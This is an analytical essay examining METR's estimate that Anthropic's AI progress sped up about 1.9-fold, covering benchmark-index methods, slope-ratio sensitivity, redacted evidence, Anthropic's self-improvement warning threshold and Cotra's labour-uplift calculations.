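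METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. It did not conclude that AI agents have shallower ideas than people, since four randomly chosen recent human records would have looked much the same. METR also could not establish how closely people had directed the agents, how many attempts had failed first or how much compute the agents had used. The models' training data may also have contained relevant ideas. In July, METR added that reports of AI contributions to such problems are hard to generalise from because they favour successes.

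The Decoder reports that METR later tried to estimate how much work the human progress had taken. By then, 82 records had brought a total speedup of 33 times. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model both gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. If the gains compound, a speedup of 33 times takes about 350 such steps, or 5,600 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

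Agents should have an advantage in dealing with failed ideas, and in May the AI company Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a direct test. For two weeks the company let two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, work on a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimizer and a few related settings. The aim was to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and the better one needed only 2,930.

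That is a 2% improvement, and it took about 10,000 training runs. Runs averaged 1.4 hours on a single chip, so brute force was practical. The experiment is good evidence that agents can do without much human judgment when tests take this little compute. We can't infer much from it about research in which a test takes a million times as much.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR also measured how much a better model helps people with this sort of work. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small, and because its task was scored automatically, the gain may be smaller on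 messier work that can't be scored this way.

### METR's November update

On 20 November, four days after the podcast, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new measurements of how well publicly released models do work relevant to AI R&D. The paper updates METR's time horizons and adds tasks that call for judgment. Companies' unreleased models may be more capable.

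A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each length. The headline horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-week horizon may finish a week-long task in an hour, and the tasks are more self-contained than most jobs, so the figure does not mean that the model works for a week or can do half of what an employee does in that time.

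The update included tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, from one week to ten by November 2027. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled around every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

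The longest tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. In January 2026, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The upper end of its range for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. Paying experts to spend weeks on each test task is slow and expensive, so measurements of longer horizons are likely to depend even more on estimates.

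METR's judgment tasks gave different results. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on test design, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The best models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so they have improved even here, though how fast is unclear. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

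This gap matters for the analogy because designing good tests is part of AI research. When a field has no easy way to check results, someone has to invent one, and models are still weak at that.

### Results on companies' own work

OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own research than METR's horizons might suggest. They complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen, citing figures OpenAI published on 18 November. The best models have a similar success rate on METR tasks that take about a week. OpenAI's researchers apparently still find the agents useful, since some spend as much as $23,000 a day on them.

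In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes this gap central to his case against imminent superintelligence. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion, are more than 110 times too long.

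A constant gap would matter less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. Some of the gap may also come from whose working speed is used to measure task length. METR's original study found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own experienced staff, its tasks are harder than METR tasks of the same length.

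Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps growing, the benchmark will become less and less useful for predicting when AI can take over research.

### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics?

Patel changed his mind on this question shortly before he interviewed Christiano. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He had been watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to verify and thinking about what that implied for AI research.

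The speedrun is the best evidence for this view. Most of the gains came from fairly ordinary ideas, and participants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If human judgment is that unreliable, AI systems may not need to match it, because they can test far more ideas. Much the same happened in OpenAI's October release.

This strategy depends on failures being cheap, but the most valuable ideas may be ones that only expensive tests reveal. AI also struggles with some work that is easy to check. OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs a trained model for its users, even though a company can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. The complexity of a large codebase therefore seems to be an obstacle too, even when the work can be checked. Patel (2026) agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that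 models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that it is a mistake to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work.

Making code run faster is the part of AI R&D most like mathematics, at least for small, self-contained programs. The new version must give the same output in less time, and a computer can check both. Small training experiments come next, because the loss can be measured automatically and with little compute, though it is noisy. Experiments at intermediate sizes are less similar, since each one takes more compute and researchers have to extrapolate from the results. Choosing research directions, designing tests of new abilities and deciding what goes into the final run are the least similar. They are more like deciding which theories are worth building, which AI has not transformed in mathematics either.

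The checkable part of machine learning therefore seems likely to surge, and the speedrun results suggest that the surge has begun. The field as a whole would speed up less. Suppose AI made four fifths of the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Research would then be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the four fifths took no time at all, research would be only five times as fast. To reach the eighteenfold speedup that Christiano's six-month figure implies, AI would also have to take over most of the judgment, or make it matter much less.

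## What does the 1.9-fold figure measure?

Christiano's evidence that AI research has already sped up comes largely from one number in a METR assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This figure is the ratio between the slopes of two lines on a chart, and it covers only Anthropic. METR's broader judgment that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also rests on evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish, though people often treat the figure and the judgment as the same finding.

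### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and how much its employees used AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which also includes measures from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), measures from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

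Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more than METR had expected.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. The check matters for the speed question too, because a company that moved compute from safety work to capabilities work could improve its models faster without any help from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three self-reported measures. In it, Anthropic also promises to give outside evaluators the access they would need to monitor such figures.

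METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

The redactions are a bigger problem than any of these conflicts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could also state its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Most of what outsiders can still examine is a chart of benchmark scores.

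### How an index turns many tests into one score

A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years. Early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of it, so the test can only separate the models in between. To get round this, Anson Ho and colleagues placed every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

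The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI uses a version of it in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, that chance rises to 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 95% for a model three units above it. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

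The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. A third model takes both, scoring 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, which means the hard test is about three units harder. The old model is level with the easy test and the new model is one unit above the hard test, so the new model is about four units ahead of the old one.

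The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about seven points wide, or about five months of progress at the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

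Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. Nobody outside the company seems to know exactly how the two indexes differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's is more influenced by progress in mathematics. He thinks this makes Anthropic's index better for spotting signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

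### Dividing one slope by another

To measure the acceleration, METR plotted Anthropic's models by date and AECI score. It estimated how many points a year the scores rose before and after October 2025, then divided the second rate by the first. The size of a point doesn't affect this ratio, because doubling every score would double both rates.

Suppose the score of a company's best model is 100 in October 2023 and rises by 10 points a year, reaching 120 in October 2025. Over the next year it rises by 19 points, to 139. The ratio is 19 divided by 10, or 1.9, so the company made as much progress in that year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier pace.

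Putting the break in the wrong place changes the result. If the later period starts in April 2025, it includes six months of slow growth. If it starts in April 2026, the earlier period includes six months of fast growth. Leaving out unreleased models can matter just as much. If the company's last public model scores 132 in July 2026 and the models that reach 139 are still internal, an analyst who uses only public models misses the last seven points of growth.

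| Choice of analysis | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in October 2025, all models | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Break in April 2025, all models | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Break in April 2026, all models | 11.8 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Break in October 2025, public models only | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |

These slopes join the first and last score in each period, whereas METR fitted lines to many models. The invented data have a true break in October 2025, so moving the date either way lowers the ratio. Real scores are noisy, so an analyst who tried several dates and kept the one with the largest ratio would tend to exaggerate the change.

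The ratio also depends on how the models are dated. Internal models have no release date, so METR used the first day most Anthropic employees could use them. A company may use a model for weeks or months before selling it. If the invented company's staff had been able to use its 139-point model two months earlier, in August, the later slope would be nearly 23 points a year and the ratio about 2.3.

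### METR's figures

METR published several numbers, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Main estimate: Anthropic's AECI growth since October 2025, divided by its earlier growth |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for the main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range of estimates when METR changed how it analysed the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | Estimate with models from all developers |
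| About 2 | Overall judgment of Anthropic's speedup on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.3 or 3 | Speedups that would not have surprised METR |

The confidence interval understates the total uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR varied those assumptions separately, which gave the wider range.

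The most important assumption is about how task difficulty is distributed. A benchmark ranks models fairly reliably, but the size of the gaps between them is harder to establish. If a test contains few very hard questions, a small rise in score near the top could reflect a large gain in ability or a modest one. In the invented example, shrinking every gap above 120 points by two fifths would reduce the 19 points to 11.4 and the ratio to 1.1. Stretching the same gaps by half would give 28.5 points and a ratio of almost 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data alone which scale is right.

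METR's estimates were all above 1, though the lowest would mean that progress had barely sped up. Something probably did change on the AECI, but the evidence for 1.9 in particular is weaker than its two significant figures suggest.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was improving, in which case the apparent acceleration is too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including the others distorts the comparison. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) likewise reports METR's warning that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have raised the 1.9-fold estimate. A company that was catching up would show a large ratio even if its current pace were ordinary.

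### One jump or a faster climb?

Two slopes can also be misleading if a company made one unusual leap. Suppose the invented company had gained nine points overnight in October 2025 and then carried on at its old rate of 10 points a year. It would still have gained 19 points by October 2026, but only 10 the following year.

Anthropic did have such a leap with Mythos Preview, a larger class of model than Opus, which arrived two months after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from an estimate of the size of that leap. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a one-time leap and that the underlying rate had not changed. He rejects that view because the unreleased models continue the steeper trend.

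On 7 November, dprkay (2026) posted several alternative versions of METR's chart, drawn by Claude Opus 5.5, in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In a version with a jump at Mythos and a new slope from then on, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raised this to 1.69. So even if Mythos was partly a one-off, the points also seem to fit a faster climb afterwards. dprkay suspects that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently.

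dprkay warned that the error bars on these fits are very large and that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

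The ratio is also weak evidence of how fast progress was at the end of the period. A company whose rate of improvement rose steadily from 10 points a year to 28 would gain 19 points over the year, and so would one that jumped from 10 to 19 on the first day and stayed there. By October 2026, the first company would be improving at 2.8 times its old rate and the second at 1.9 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with both patterns, but Christiano's argument depends on something like the first, in which each gain speeds up the next.

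### What the ratio leaves out

Anthropic staff report effects much larger than 1.9-fold on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji and said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR gave these answers little weight. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

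Researchers use the term labour uplift for how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to calculate it from the growth in code, assuming that each line was as good as before. Every economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree. Earlier, when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this would mean AI helped as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

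None of these estimates contradicts the 1.9-fold figure. Faster coding does not make experiments run faster, so labour uplift should be larger than the speedup in model progress.

The assessment covers one company, so it can't show that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, though headlines sometimes suggested this. The 1.4 estimate is METR's nearest figure for the industry, and even that includes Anthropic's own models. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell success from failure, and says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. There is good reason to take that limit seriously, because OpenAI's figures show agents doing much worse on its internal research than benchmarks suggest.

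### An earlier acceleration

Epoch AI had already found almost the same ratio in older data. The best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, or about 1.9 times as fast. That comparison used models from all developers and did not involve Anthropic's internal models.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, used it to predict later scores, and judged it mainly by its errors over the next six months. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved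 roughly two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The earlier period in METR's ratio runs from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic released its first reasoning model only in February 2025. The baseline therefore includes almost a year of slower progress from before that release, while the later period includes none. Part of the 1.9-fold figure could reflect the acceleration that came with reasoning models. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the speedup in late 2025.

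It also shows that progress on an index can nearly double in speed without AI doing much of the research. In 2024 the likely cause was a new training method that people invented. The 2026 acceleration may well have a different cause, but nobody can determine it from the slope.

On the other hand, if both accelerations are real and the indexes are comparable, the accelerations multiply, and Anthropic is now improving about 3.6 times as fast as leading developers did before April 2024. This figure is rough because the two estimates use different indexes and different sets of models, but the period METR compared with 2026 was already fast by historical standards.

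### Anthropic's threshold of two

Whether the true ratio is just above or just below 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the speed of progress as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, the company described this threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than before.

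The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is hard to dispute because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

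METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed it.

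Anthropic also estimates the speedup in its system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe how it tested them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 in a card for one of the smaller Haiku models. Adding the newest internal models raised the second estimate to 1.9, the same as METR's. The figures of 1.97 in August, 1.5 in September and 1.9 in November are not evidence of a trend, because Anthropic and METR calculated them from different data and all of them fall within METR's confidence interval.

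The threshold and the 1.9 also have different baselines. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the rate before AI began to help. METR's baseline ends in October 2025, when Anthropic's programmers had already been using AI assistants for some time. If AI had already made progress 10% faster during that period, a ratio of 1.9 against METR's baseline would be about 2.1 against the policy's. The figure might also need to be adjusted downward if the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI has caused. A company could therefore use accurate numbers to argue either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

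Anthropic's evidence had been weaker earlier in the year. In its February report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By the autumn, Anthropic and METR were arguing about how large that speedup was.

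### Saturated tests and hidden evidence

METR warned that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. This makes the most recent scores, which determine the later slope, the least precise. On a 200-question test, the statistical uncertainty in a model's estimated ability is about five times as large at a score of 99% as at 50%. Harder tests help, but there are few, so each has a large influence on the result.

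This could bias the ratio in either direction. If the marking key contains wrong answers, no model can reach 100%, and the index will understate the newest models' capabilities. It will overstate them if developers train their models on problems very like those in the benchmarks. METR listed such overfitting among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's next update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

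Because the public evidence is so fragile, a lot depends on what Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the index, which is only the part it was free to present. This reading has some support, since METR had seen the removed material when it settled on a speedup of about two and would probably not have chosen that figure if the material clearly contradicted it. But METR still would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3, a slightly wider range than the confidence interval on the index alone. The removed material did not let the team estimate the acceleration precisely, and not every member agreed with the central judgment.

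Anthropic has not disputed the result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects to reach its own warning threshold soon, and points out that OpenAI has published much more about its internal work.

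A UK House of Commons committee has since asked to see the missing evidence. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the unredacted report, a trade-off the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in private.

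Also on 4 December, Anthropic released a chart of its pretraining loss over time, which outsiders had not seen before, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had already released its own chart. Loss does not depend on the choice of benchmark questions, so it avoids some of the problems with the AECI. But pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so a speedup that came mainly from better reinforcement learning would raise Anthropic's AECI scores without affecting the loss.

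## How much of the speedup comes from AI itself?

Anthropic's faster pace supports Christiano's argument only to the extent that AI caused it. A speedup from hiring more people or finding a better training method would be ordinary progress rather than a sign of a feedback loop. According to Bot Mutiny, METR attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, to AI, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped start the speedup in late 2025.

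At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic gained an extra 0.9 years of progress each year. AI's 80 per cent share of that gain is 0.72 years, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, and everything else alone would have raised it to 1.18 times.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, a doubling in the pace of progress crosses the company's early warning threshold only if it is plausibly attributable to AI automating research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. "Plausibly attributable" is a fairly weak requirement, and METR's 80% would satisfy it.

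### What METR could publish about the causes

Most of the argument for the 80% figure is not public. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains why progress is still fast. METR also did not publish separate estimates of AI's contribution to each stage of training. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion about training compute and some of what Anthropic's researchers said in interviews.

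One researcher's account, reported by Brinsa, suggests how AI might have this effect. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more. This fits the NanoGPT speedrun, where most of the work went into ideas that failed, and METR's finding that AI mainly helps people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI working alone cannot yet make major advances in the parts of training that matter most, but Anthropic's researchers saw some "signs of life" there.

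Other researchers gave different explanations. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher's "favored interpretation" appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, so METR reached its 80% figure by weighing conflicting testimony and data that nobody else can check. A claim of "more than half" is easier to defend than 80%.

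### Training methods, a slow baseline and hiring

The most obvious alternative explanation for the speedup is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had already linked it, through reasoning models, to an earlier acceleration. Developers first used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount many times without much change in total compute. These gains run out once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. At the time, the length of tasks that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year.

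Task length was still growing at about that rate in METR's November update, even though dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may now be too high to double again. So either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than expected, or something else sustained the growth. AI assistance is a natural candidate, but the data on task length can't identify the cause. Kaplan's data from December give another reason to doubt that reinforcement learning explains everything. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it could not have directly caused that drop.

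METR saw Anthropic's training compute for each domain, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, so it should have noticed a sudden increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning. A better way of using the same compute would be harder to rule out. That would count as algorithmic progress, and people could have discovered it without much help from AI.

The slow earlier period that METR warned about would also weaken the case, because a return to a normal pace needs no special cause. In that case, METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers may be a better guide, though it also has problems because AI assistance differs between companies.

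Hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring also sped up. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but if it grew that fast before October 2025, that growth was already contributing to the earlier pace. New experts also take time to train.

### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra published a calculation on 6 November of how much AI must be helping each researcher. Her starting point is that researchers improve algorithms, while training compute comes from chips. If total progress doubles in speed while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double in speed.

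Suppose algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier growth in effective compute, and training compute supplied the rest. For total progress to become m times as fast, algorithmic progress must become

(m − (1 − s)) / s

times as fast. For example, if s is 0.5 and m is 1.9, compute still contributes 0.5, so algorithms must contribute 1.4 where they used to contribute 0.5. That is 2.8 times as much.

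Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips. To make progress 2.8 times as fast through labour alone, a company needs about 7.8 times as much labour (2.8²).

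With s at 0.5, three values of m give very different results:

| Total speedup | Algorithmic speedup | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 1.72 (80% of that speedup) | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.4 (estimate for all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Cotra used rounder numbers. She thought doubling total progress would need algorithmic progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to an s of two thirds to a half. She widened the range to 2 to 3 because the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, then squared it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

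She then raised her estimate to about 10 to allow for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset diminishing returns and kept progress steady. Once progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to help more each month just to maintain the new pace.

This correction can be large. If, at the old pace, the research effort needed for each improvement doubled every year, a company making algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast would reach harder problems sooner. A labour uplift of 6 at the start would then have to rise to about 10 after three months and about 16 after six. The doubling time is invented, and Cotra calls her figure of 10 very uncertain. But if the rest of her calculation holds, the uplift needed today should be higher than the one needed at the start.

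An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because ten people have to divide the work and keep each other informed, so they don't get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

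The result also depends on giving labour and experiment compute equal weight. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a slightly larger weight for labour, 0.55 against 0.45 for compute, which lowers the required uplift from 7.8 to 6.5. If labour's weight were only 0.4, the same speedup would need an uplift of 13. Nobody has measured these weights well at a leading AI company.

### How much of earlier progress came from algorithms?

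A larger s also makes the required uplift smaller. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold, with equal contributions from both, so s would be 0.5. If efficiency grew ninefold instead, s would be two thirds, because a ninefold increase is two threefold increases and efficiency would therefore supply two of the three.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If "dominated" means three quarters of that growth, a labour uplift of only 4.8 would be enough to explain METR's 1.9, and 3.8 would explain the 1.72. At nine tenths, the figures fall to 4.0 and 3.2. His remark partly supports Christiano's case, since AI can speed up algorithms more readily than chip production. But it also means that AI could have caused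 the speedup METR found while helping researchers much less than Cotra supposed.

Some of Kaplan's published scores show how much progress can come after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had about the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differ even more, scoring 127 and 149 with losses of about 0.904 and 0.902. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, about 0.876, and scored 137.

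We can't read s directly from these figures, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a gain with no change in loss is not purely algorithmic. But the figures are evidence that progress between 2024 and 2025 did not come mostly from larger pretraining runs.

Around the time Kaplan's piece appeared, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 机器之心 reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders had also overestimated how fast that compute was growing, algorithms must have contributed more than they thought. However, s describes growth before October 2025, and these models came later.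 Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. Those are among the models that matter most for the recent speedup.

Cotra's method also treats points on the index as a measure of effective compute. If the same increase in effective compute has recently added more points than it used to, the index would overstate how much algorithmic progress has sped up.

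### More compute for experiments

Cotra's labour figures assume that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. That assumption may be wrong, as Karthik Tadepalli argued on 28 November, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce several times as many ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Tadepalli calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that this extra compute would bring AI's share of the speedup below 50%.

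The effect on labour uplift is even larger. In the same case, where algorithmic progress is 2.8 times as fast, researchers need an uplift of 7.8 if experiment compute stays on its old trend. An uplift of 2.8 would be enough if Anthropic also increased experiment compute to 2.8 times its trend.

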